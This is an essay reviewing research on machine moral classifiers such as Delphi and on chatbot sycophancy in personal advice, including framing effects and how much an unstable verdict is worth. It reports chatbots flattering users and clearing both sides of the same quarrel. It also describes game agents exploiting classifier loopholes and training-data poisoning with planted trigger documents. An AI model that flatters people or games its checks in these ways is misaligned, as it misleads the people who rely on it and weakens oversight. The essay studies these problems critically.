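Delphi is too large to run at every step of a long game, so Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used it before play began. Their program, GALAD, uses a small language model, trained on records of other games, to propose commands. The researchers ran Delphi on each recorded command in its context and multiplied that example's training loss by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is the probability Delphi gave to the "bad" label. A command with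 a P(bad) of 0.9 therefore had a tenth of the weight of one with a P(bad) of 0. After this training, the small model proposed fewer harmful commands, and GALAD could play without Delphi.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared GALAD with the RoBERTa conscience on Jiminy Cricket, using a harm score that ignores severity. GALAD had a harm score of 1.26 and earned 3.76% of the points, while the RoBERTa version had a harm score of 1.48 and earned 3.39%. They describe this as a 25% reduction in harm. GALAD's harm score was only 15% lower, but the 25% figure fits harm per percentage point of progress, which was 0.33 for GALAD and 0.44 for the RoBERTa version.

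In another respect, the comparison understates Delphi's benefit, because GALAD had learned from more game records than the RoBERTa version. When the researchers gave the RoBERTa version the same records, its harm score rose to 2.16, and GALAD's was 42% lower. The extra records had apparently taught the program more ways to do damage, and Delphi's weighting more than offset this.

Adding more moral feedback made GALAD worse. The researchers used a smaller version of Delphi to reduce the program's reward during play whenever Delphi rated an action unacceptable. Progress fell from 3.76% to 2.45%, and harm rose from 1.26 to 1.53. They suggest that the program had trouble learning from two noisy and conflicting goals at once.

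Perfect labels brought the harm score down to 0.45, but they are perfect only in the sense that they match the scoring. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes in context, the workers agreed with the label's direction, good or bad, 67% of the time. Breaking into a house, for example, is always labelled bad in the games, whatever has happened before. Some of the gap between Delphi and the perfect labels may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement.

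More recent work shows how large the trade-off can be. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player picks from listed options. They trained separate classifiers to detect deception, stealing, killing and other violations from the scene and the option. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy. The game-playing agents had already learned to score as many points as possible, and the researchers did not retrain them. Instead, during play, they mixed each agent's probabilities for the options with probabilities based on the classifiers.

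The table gives results for ten games. Violations are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Same agent, classifiers given half the weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Same agent, classifiers given all the weight | 11.9 | 95 |
| Conscience applied during training | 27.7 | 106 |
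| Guided by the games' own labels | 13.1 | 82 |

Giving the classifiers half the weight removed the extra violations, but also about 80% of the points that the trained agent had earned beyond random play, so on these totals the steered agent was hardly better than random. The totals slightly understate the method's benefit, because they average over agents that were each steered away from one kind of violation. The half-weight agent usually did better than random play on the kind it was meant to avoid, with violation scores of 79 for deception and 75 for intending harm.

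Like Jiminy Cricket, the conscience applied during training lowered the value of any action that a classifier flagged. It prevented nearly as many violations and lowered the score by only two points, probably because an agent that learns under the rule can find other ways to score. An agent trained without the rule has learned plans that depend on forbidden moves, and the classifiers keep interrupting those plans. But changing a conscience applied during training requires retraining the agent, which Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to avoid.

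### Delphi inside other software

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi as a starting point for detecting hate speech. They further trained Delphi and the models it was built from, T5-11B and UNICORN, on the same small samples from two collections of posts. People and a model together produced the first, Dynahate, in four rounds of increasing difficulty. The second, Latent Hatred, contains indirect abuse by hate groups and their followers on Twitter.

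With 100 training examples, Delphi beat the better of the two other models by 4.05% on Dynahate and 5.81% on Latent Hatred. (One version for Dynahate used 100 examples from each round, 400 in all.) On data unlike the training examples, such as posts from Latent Hatred after training on Dynahate, it led by 8.51% and 1.31%.

Delphi was made by training UNICORN on moral examples, so its lead over UNICORN is good evidence that the moral training helped, though it's less clear which part of the training was responsible. The Norm Bank includes posts labelled as offensive or not, so Delphi had already been trained on something very close to hate-speech detection. Testing a version trained without those posts would show how much the other moral examples contributed.

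Delphi's verdicts also improved short stories. The language model GPT-2 wrote several candidates for the next sentence, and Delphi picked the one it rated most morally positive. Crowdworkers scored 100 of the finished stories for qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty, and for whether the characters ended up better or worse off. Stories written with Delphi's selections scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives, with no loss of language quality.

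One of the alternatives used a sentiment classifier, which gives higher scores to cheerful sentences. Delphi did better, which suggests that it was detecting more than cheerfulness. However, crowdworkers scored the stories, and Delphi had learned to predict the opinions of similar crowdworkers. The test shows that Delphi could choose sentences they liked, but readers with other moral views might have scored the stories lower.

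In conversation, a moral classifier can supply a reason as well as a label. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Canary, a model that reads a conversation, decides whether the latest remark calls for caution or outside help, and writes a relevant rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others." The version first trained on Delphi's Norm Bank chose the right safety label 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the same base model without earlier moral training. Earlier training on Social Chemistry alone gave no improvement (73.1%).

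Canary was wrong on more than a fifth of the test cases, although some of those labels were disputable because the annotators often disagreed. Even so, when Kim and colleagues added its rules to GPT-3's instructions in 600 conversations, human judges preferred replies generated with the rules two to three times as often as those generated without them. With the rules, GPT-3 matched the overall quality of Instruct GPT-3, a version with much more additional training, and was better at encouraging good behaviour.

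The preference test doesn't show how often users would have to put up with Canary's mistakes in everyday use, which matters because most everyday remarks are harmless and a false alarm could prompt the chatbot to lecture somebody about nothing. The researchers took the 600 test conversations from a dataset full of bad behaviour and chose ones that Canary had flagged as more than casual. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Canary sometimes flags casual talk and sometimes writes irrelevant rules.

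These Delphi experiments all used models from 2022 or earlier. A developer today could ask a general chatbot to rank the sentences or write the rule, so a specially trained moral model might no longer add anything.

### Sorting the text that models learn from

Developers now use harm classifiers to sort the text that language models learn from, because there is far too much of it for people to read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed sexual material and sensitive personal information before training. Beam's developers then gave it separate safety training, so the filters were only one of its safeguards.

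When severely harmful documents are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose one document in a thousand is severely harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. In a million documents, it flags 900 severely harmful ones and 29,970 others. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but only 2.9% of the documents it flags are severely harmful.

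In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a harm classifier in a way that means false alarms do little damage. The classifier scored about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the researchers treated scores of 3 or more as harmful. The flagged documents made up 5.5% of the text.

Minder and colleagues kept these documents and had a language model comment briefly on each one in the voice of an assistant with good values. A false alarm therefore added one unnecessary comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers also added comments to an equal amount of randomly chosen benign text, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful material. Together, the comments lengthened the training text by 0.55%.

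They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters this way. The models were better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers than a model trained on the same text without comments, and better than one that learned nothing from the flagged documents. When the comments appeared from the start of training, the models also made safer choices in moral dilemmas they had not seen. These results are stronger evidence that the comments helped than that the classifier did. The main versions all used the same selection of documents, so comparing them can't show whether using a better classifier, or choosing documents at random, would have changed the result.

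False alarms do more harm when flagged documents are deleted. Minder's team used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which based its filters on 600,000 samples scored for safety. Its researchers also rewrote harmful passages to include an explanation of the harm, so that they would not lose historical and scientific information.

Deleting text may affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. This may be because abuse and objections to abuse share many words. In the ProsocialDialog experiments, a chatbot guided by rules of thumb disagreed with toxic comments more often than a version without the rules (38.7% against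 14.8%), but an automatic detector also labelled more of its replies offensive (19.3% against 6.0%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the detector misclassified rejections of insults as insults.

*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found no systematic loss of image quality from filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data, although there were signs of less variety at 100,000 images. Ordinary training afterwards undid some of the protection, so a developer who relies on filtering alone could lose much of it while improving the model for other reasons.

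Moderating a public forum is harder than sorting training data, even with the same error rates. If the classifier in the example above sent its flagged posts to human reviewers, they would read about 34 posts for each severe one. That might be worthwhile if severe posts included threats of violence. If the classifier deleted flagged posts automatically, it would remove about 33 others for each severe one, and the people who wrote them would have good reason to complain.

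### Why the errors did little damage

In the games and the stories, the classifier only had to compare options, so an error that affected every option equally made no difference. Suppose two candidate sentences should get moral scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier adds 0.3 to both because they mention a birthday party. It still picks the better one. If it had to approve or reject each sentence separately, with a threshold of 0.5, the same error would make it approve the second sentence, which it should reject. Hate-speech detection and moderation usually involve judging each post separately, so this kind of error can change their results.

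Mistakes also did little harm. A missed harmful action in a text adventure hurts only a fictional character, and after a false alarm removes one command from the list, the program can usually choose another that is nearly as good. In MACHIAVELLI, however, good substitutes were scarce. Its classifiers were right much more often than the RoBERTa conscience, but the agents lost most of their advantage because the remaining options led to fewer points.

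Other parts of each system limited what the classifier could do. Delphi could choose only among sentences GPT-2 had written, so even its worst choice was a plausible sentence. GPT-3 wrote the reply with Canary's rule as input, and could in principle ignore a rule that made no sense. These limits also restrict how much a classifier can help, since one that only ranks options can't produce a good result when every option is bad.

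Finally, very few of the inputs came from anyone who was trying to fool the classifier.

| Use | Source of the inputs | Test of deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa conscience in Jiminy Cricket | Commands from a language model | None reported |
| GALAD | Records of earlier games | None reported |
| MACHIAVELLI classifiers | Scenes and options from the games | None reported |
| Story re-ranking | Sentences from GPT-2 | None reported |
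| Canary | Conversations with GPT-3 playing the badly behaved speaker | None aimed at Canary |
| Hate-speech detection | Social media posts and Dynahate | Partial: Dynahate's later rounds were made to be harder |
| Comments on training text | Mostly web documents | Attacks on the finished model, not on the classifier |

Dynahate comes closest to a hostile test, but its examples already existed when Delphi was tested on them, so nobody saw Delphi's answers and rewrote a post until it passed. The attacks in Minder's study included persuasive rewordings and a program that kept refining its requests. They show how the trained model responds to such attacks, but they don't measure how easily someone could get a harmful document past the classifier.

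The game-playing programs can learn to exploit their classifiers' mistakes without human help. If the classifier flags "kill lizard" but passes "squeeze lizard", and both earn points, a program that learns from points will tend to settle on "squeeze lizard". The score of 1.90 already includes the effect of any loopholes the program found in 15,000 training steps. As with other imperfect targets, a longer search or a more capable program could find more.

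Sorting training text probably exposes a classifier to fewer attacks, but a small number of planted documents can still compromise a model. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) treats pretraining as a stage that typically involves no active attacks. Nearly all the documents probably are harmless in this sense, since most of their writers have never thought about the filter. But the poisoning experiments described earlier needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger. Even if a filter caught 90% of the planted documents, an attacker could get 250 through by planting 2,500. A harm filter might not catch any, because a document that trains a model to produce gibberish after an odd phrase contains nothing that looks immoral.

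## What a swayable system does to people who ask it for advice

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel tell the story from their own side. They usually aren't trying to fool it, but a one-sided account can be enough to change its verdict.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to refuse his brother a loan. He says that the brother still owes him £500 from last year. He leaves out that he once lived in the brother's spare room for three months without paying rent, because it doesn't strike him as relevant. The chatbot replies that he did nothing wrong. The brother then asks whether he was wrong to be angry about the refusal. He starts with the three months, forgets to mention the £500, and gets the same answer. Neither man has lied, but each now has what looks like an impartial opinion in his favour.

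Both men have manipulated the chatbot without intending to, since they described the same quarrel differently. Their method may also work better than insisting on their innocence, because leaving out an awkward fact adds nothing suspicious to the account. Insisting on innocence tended to backfire with the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested.

### Clearing both sides of the same quarrel

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmItheAsshole where the forum had decided the writer was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other party's point of view. They then asked 11 models whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong, allowing only two answers. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts.

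In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother tells her "you know nothing". GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story. Gemini cleared only the daughter.

Testing both sides helps to separate flattery from unusual moral views. A model that disagreed with Reddit would blame the daughter and clear the mother, and the test would not count that as flattery. But a model might also judge that neither person did anything seriously wrong, and with only two answers available, it would consistently have to clear both. GPT-4o may also have softened or dropped some facts when it changed sides, so the models may sometimes have judged different evidence. This makes the test a less clean measure of flattery but also more realistic, because people in real quarrels leave things out too.

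Newer chatbots still do this, and how often they do it depends on how people reach them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of these pairs through four chatbots, using both the public websites and the API, which other software uses to send requests to a model.

| Chatbot | Clears both sides, API | Clears both sides, website | Most that a website clearance can be worth |
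|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% | 72% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the website rates, assuming that the wronged party and the wrongdoer are equally likely to ask for advice. Before the verdict, there is therefore a 50% chance that the person asking is the wronged party. ChatGPT cleared both sides 44.6% of the time, so it must have cleared at least 44.6% of the wrongdoers. If it cleared only that share of wrongdoers and every wronged party, 69% of the people it cleared would be wronged parties (1 ÷ 1.446), and the true figure can't be higher. Being cleared is therefore some evidence that you were in the right, but much less than most people would expect from an impartial judge.

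Most research on flattery may understate how much chatbots flatter the public. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. For three of the four chatbots they tested, the website version cleared both sides about twice as often as the API version. They suggest this is because companies add instructions on their websites that make the chatbot warmer, although their study can't identify the cause. DeepSeek cleared both sides less often on its website, which they suggest may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That explanation is hard to accept without more evidence, since the same company also runs the API.

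Klem and Peters also had GPT-4o check how often each chatbot accepted the user's framing of a conflict without challenging it. ChatGPT did so in about 93% of replies on the website and 63% through the API. These figures are probably too high, because in a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4o judged that 53 accepted the user's framing, while two human readers counted 31 and 36. *FIGS* (2026) raises a related problem with ELEPHANT, which scores single replies and treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The both-sides test avoids this problem because it needs no scorer.

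### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

An unreliable verdict matters more if people act on it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people do. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind.

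They then recruited 1,851 US residents and gave each of them one answer and one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge in front of it. Most people normally approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger. Half of the versions attributed the answer to ChatGPT and the rest to a "moral advisor".

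The advice influenced judgements in both dilemmas. When it came from the supposed moral advisor, it reversed the majority view about pushing the stranger. Naming ChatGPT as the source did not remove the influence. In the switch dilemma, the label made no clear difference. In the bridge dilemma, the advice seemed to have less effect with the ChatGPT label, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Krügel and colleagues describe the effects as almost the same, but the label may have made some people a little more careful.

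Most participants didn't notice how much the advice had affected them. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. But the judgements they said they would have made on their own also leaned towards the advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these answers should have been similar across the groups. Participants thought only 67% of other people would have made the same judgement without advice.

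The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results, but people who found the advice persuasive may have remembered it better. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows that opposite answers pushed people apart, but not how far each answer moved them.

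Training in ethics may not prevent this influence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, also found shifts in moral judgement among military cadets whose education included ethical decision-making. But it tested only one type of dilemma, with fixed recommendations.

An update to a system that advises millions of people can also change the advice all of them get at once. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A user who asked the same question before and after the update could get different advice.

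### Flattering answers and apologies

People have to decide whether to apologise more often than they have to decide what to do about a runaway trolley. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on such everyday decisions with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, which the researchers had adapted from posts where Reddit users blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical.

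Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares the ratings in the flattering and critical conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
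| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The same pattern appeared in the messages, where 75% of the people who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. A warm tone made no significant difference to either rating, so the approval itself mattered. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the source label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them. This supports Krügel's finding that telling people they are dealing with a machine gives them little protection.

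These experiments don't show that flattery leaves people worse off than no advice. They had no neutral group, so the half-point gap in the live chats could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

It is also uncertain whether the participants in the live chats owed anyone an apology. Cheng, Lee and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts in their 2025 preprint, and nobody heard the other side. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because Reddit's readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, but there participants only said what they would do in a situation that wasn't theirs.

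Flattering replies are common outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts whose readers had blamed the writer, and on average the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of them. Missing information can't fully explain this approval, because the forum's readers had also heard only the writer's side.

The same study also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, including lying and forgery. A typical model explicitly endorsed the actions in roughly a tenth of them. The reported endorsement rate is much higher, at 47%, because it leaves out replies that took no explicit position, and a typical model took one on only about 1,430 statements. Some of the remaining replies may still have encouraged people, given how participants interpreted neutral answers.

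### What high ratings measure

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which some users rated machine advice on moral questions as comparable to human counsel, or more trustworthy. These ratings are evidence that chatbots can write advice that people find thoughtful and clear. They show very little about whether a chatbot would give the same advice if the user described the same situation differently.

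A rater normally sees one answer to one version of a story. Both brothers in the loan quarrel might give the chatbot full marks, so its average rating would be excellent even though it had told each that he was in the right. Somebody would have to read both conversations to detect the problem.

Flattery can also raise the ratings directly. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They were more willing to return to the same adviser, by about 13% in the first and third experiments. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its approval, but the direction of cause is unclear, because being told they were right may have led them to call the adviser objective.

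Companies use similar ratings to train chatbots, so users' preferences can make the chatbots more flattering. In *Social Sycophancy*, an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of human preferences. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, so these preferences don't directly explain why chatbots accept it.

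### Reasons to ask anyway

A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little or nothing, and some people have nobody else to consult. Surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues suggest that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of US teenagers have used it instead of people for serious conversations. Even a flawed second opinion may be useful to someone who would otherwise brood alone.

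The experiments also give some support to the case for machine advice. The critical replies were more likely to mention the other person and discuss their point of view, and the people who read them apologised more often. If the criticism caused part of that difference, a chatbot can help people see their own mistakes. Users rated the critical replies only slightly lower. A company that offered candid advice might lose some users to a more flattering competitor, but these results don't suggest that most people would refuse to listen.

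Friends also flatter and tend to hear one side first, but a chatbot usually lacks the checks that a friend may have. A friend may know the other person, remember events that the asker leaves out, and have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

Jiang and colleagues do not consider Delphi ready to guide people's daily decisions. That is sensible for a program that answers in a few words and is easily swayed. The same caution is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because people ask it about their quarrels whether or not its makers recommend it. Krügel and colleagues would like chatbots to decline questions that require a moral stance, but they admit that a chatbot may not recognise an everyday dilemma as a moral one.

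### Asking questions and arguing both sides

When a chatbot does answer, Krügel and colleagues would prefer it to give arguments on both sides with a caveat. They also suggest that users learn to ask for alternative arguments. They tested neither idea, and none of the experiments above compared a chatbot that gives verdicts with one that asks questions first. A question such as "What would your brother say about this?" might lead the user to mention the missing three months, but the user would still decide how to answer it. Arguments on both sides may also fail if people read them as approval, as they did with Cheng's neutral replies.

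Asking models for blunt advice has had mixed results. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues added a request for direct advice, even if critical, to the prompt and compared the models' verdicts with the forum's. GPT-4o then missed 41% of the writers who were at fault, down from 52%, but wrongly blamed 10% of the others, up from 5%. Llama 4 Scout missed 8%, down from 34%, but wrongly blamed 77%, up from 38%. Llama mostly became more willing to blame people, including many who had done nothing wrong. None of the methods the researchers tried improved on the ordinary prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

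A user can also run the both-sides test by describing the quarrel from the other person's point of view in a new conversation. If the chatbot clears that narrator too, its first verdict deserves very little weight. If it blames that narrator, the result is harder to interpret, because the user wrote both versions and may have argued the other person's case badly.

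## Whether a judge that can be swayed deserves any trust

The ease with which people can change a moral classifier's verdict suggests an argument for ignoring it altogether:

1. The verdict varies with morally irrelevant features of the description.
2. A reliable judge's verdict would not vary with such features.
3. A verdict from an unreliable judge gives us no reason to believe it.
4. So the classifier's verdict gives us no reason to believe it.

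The experiments on wording support the first claim, although flip rates ranged from a few per cent to more than half. It is less clear that a reliable judge would never vary, because irrelevant features sway people too. A judge who sometimes varies may also still tell us something.

### Framing effects in people

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgement caused by how a case is presented rather than by its facts. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. When the researchers described the same options by the number who would die, only 22% chose it.

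*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments on this kind of rewording, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each version to different people, the average effect was half a standard deviation, or 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. On a yes-or-no question that would otherwise divide people evenly, the uncorrected effect means that roughly 60% say yes under one wording and 40% under the other, and the corrected effect means roughly 54% and 46%.

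Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether philosophers' moral judgements are less biased than other people's. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants chose between programmes for dealing with a disease or a nuclear accident, and rated two trolley dilemmas involving a runaway boxcar. Everyone rated diverting the boxcar. Some also rated pushing a hiker into its path, and the rest rated dropping someone there by pulling a lever.

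| Judgement | Who | One presentation | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the risky programme | Philosophers | 79% (number who die) | 32% (number saved) |
| Preferred the risky programme | Other academics | 83% (number who die) | 43% (number saved) |
| Rated pushing and diverting the same | Everyone | 45% (pushing first) | 24% (diverting first) |
| Rated dropping and diverting the same | Everyone | 70% (dropping first) | 46% (diverting first) |

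Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the framing and order effects did not shrink. Familiarity with the problems didn't help either. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated the two boxcar cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the diverting case came second. For other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, and the groups were small enough that the study could also have missed a modest benefit of expertise. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a philosophy site, reports that later work confirmed that order affects moral philosophers as much as other people.

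Some of these changes might be reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean *at least* 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because experts presumably knew the numbers were exact and the wording still swayed them. The effect also weakened in the second problem each person saw, although the wording was just as ambiguous.

Ethics professors' judgements also vary with how a case is presented. Anyone who calls classifiers unreliable for that reason has to say the same of the professors, or explain how much variation is too much.

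### How much instability is too much

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepted much of that consequence in 2008. He argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that in those circumstances an intuition is justified only if we can also infer it from something else we believe. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out this argument and then replies to it.

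Demaree-Cotton agrees that unreliable intuitions would need such support. But she argues that framing effects make intuitions unreliable only if the frame is likely to determine what a person concludes, and she estimates how likely that is from published experiments. In one of them, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. Among people who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse when the buyer was a friend. Among those who read the friend version first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have judged the same way in either order. Across 30 statistically significant effects, this share averaged 80%, which she thinks is probably enough to give an intuition some initial justification. She also expects everyday convictions to be more stable than opinions about strange dilemmas.

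McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups is not the probability that a given person would change their mind, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The 22% in the car experiment is therefore the minimum share of people who would change their minds. As many as 12% could have changed in one direction and 34% in the other, leaving only 54% unchanged. So Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the highest stability consistent with the experiments.

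Researchers have to show each person both versions to find the real figure. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgements. But people may remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it. A classifier can judge both versions with no memory of the first, so its flip rate directly measures what researchers have to estimate for people. A 20% flip rate for a classifier is therefore not equivalent to a 20-point difference between groups of people.

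We could measure a judge's stability perfectly and still not know how often the judge is right. Suppose 20% of someone's yes-or-no judgements change when a case is framed differently. Each of those is wrong under one of the two frames, so if both frames are equally common, they produce errors in 10% of all cases. The other 80% of judgements might all be right or all be wrong, so the total error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. For example, a classifier that has learned its annotators' prejudices may repeat them under every wording.

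Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a 45% chance of error is clearly too high for a justified belief, but he sets no exact limit. McDonald and colleagues say the acceptable level depends on what is at stake, and that seems right for machines too.

Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether people may trust their own intuitions without further support, and concludes that they may not. For classifiers, this is the normal starting point, because any reason to believe a classifier's verdict has to come from something else, such as its record on similar cases. We therefore can't accept a verdict on its own, but this leaves open how much it adds to other evidence.

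### What an unstable verdict is worth

A verdict is evidence if the classifier gives it more often when it is true than when it is false. This can hold even if wording has a large effect. Suppose half the acts in a collection are wrongful, and a classifier condemns 80% of the wrongful acts and 20% of the acceptable ones when the descriptions are neutral, but only 50% and 5% when they are flattering. If flattery never turns approval into condemnation, it changes 22.5% of the verdicts.

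| Description | Verdict | Chance that the act is wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wrong | 80% |
| Neutral | Acceptable | 20% |
| Flattering | Wrong | 91% |
| Flattering | Acceptable | 34% |

Without the classifier, the chance would be 50% in every row, so all four verdicts are informative. A flattering description makes approval weaker evidence but condemnation stronger evidence, because the classifier condemned the act despite the description. A reader who can't tell whether a description is flattering learns less from the verdict.

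Wording can also affect how strongly a judge holds a view without changing the view. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that this is a problem for moral philosophy even if people's verdicts are fairly stable. It is also a problem for classifiers when people treat the score as a degree of confidence. An edit that lowers the score for wrongfulness from 0.9 to 0.6 may leave the label unchanged, in which case the flip rate does not count it.

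So an unreliable judge's verdict can give you a reason for belief, but it may not when the person who wants approval controls the process. Suppose every wrongdoer in the example keeps rewriting the case until the classifier approves, and shows you only the approval. Innocent people ask once, with a neutral description, and 80% of them get approval. An approved act now has a 56% chance of being wrongful, up from 50% before you saw the approval, so approval from the same classifier has become slight evidence of guilt.

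### Why the comparison with people may flatter machines

Retrying like this is much easier with a machine. A friend who heard five versions of the same quarrel in one evening would become suspicious, but a chatbot usually has no record of what the user tried in other conversations. Experiments on people don't measure the effect of retrying, because the researchers assign each participant a frame and nobody searches for the most effective one. Demaree-Cotton considers the related worry that several frames might act at once. If five independent frames each had a 20% chance of changing a judgement, there would be a 67% chance that at least one changed it. She replies that nobody had tested how frames combine. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results with trivial edits are some evidence that retrying works on chatbots.

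Copies of the same model also share their flaws, so a phrase that fools one will fool the rest. If eleven people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 99% of the time. With eleven copies of a model that is right 80% of the time, the majority verdict is still right only 80% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

People's mistakes are often not independent either. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, a majority vote of the philosophers would have chosen the risky programme under one wording and the safe programme under the other. Consulting more people gives little protection if they all hear the same loaded description. Human advisers have an advantage partly because they draw on different sources, as when one friend has heard the brother's side of the quarrel. A shared flaw does have one benefit, since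 a developer who manages to correct it can correct every copy of the model.

A third difference is that a person can answer for a judgement. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a model such as Delphi lacks the agency to do so. The crowdworkers who labelled its examples could each have defended their own judgements, but Delphi uses those judgements to produce new ones that the workers neither made nor control. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but Talat and colleagues point out that a moral prediction hidden inside a larger system would be hard to contest on principle.

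The law could still hold the company responsible, as it does when a car's brakes fail. An injured person may then get compensation, but there is no one who made the judgement and can reconsider it. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but ChatGPT has given reasons for both sides of the trolley problem.

### Pooled opinions and the authority of a verdict

Even a perfectly stable and accurate classifier would not satisfy Talat and colleagues, who call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They object partly to averaging people's moral judgements. In a historical contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight, but they argue that averaging doesn't work for morality because moral questions have no single verifiable answer. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudices against Roma people, and a model trained on their judgements could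 learn to approve of discrimination.

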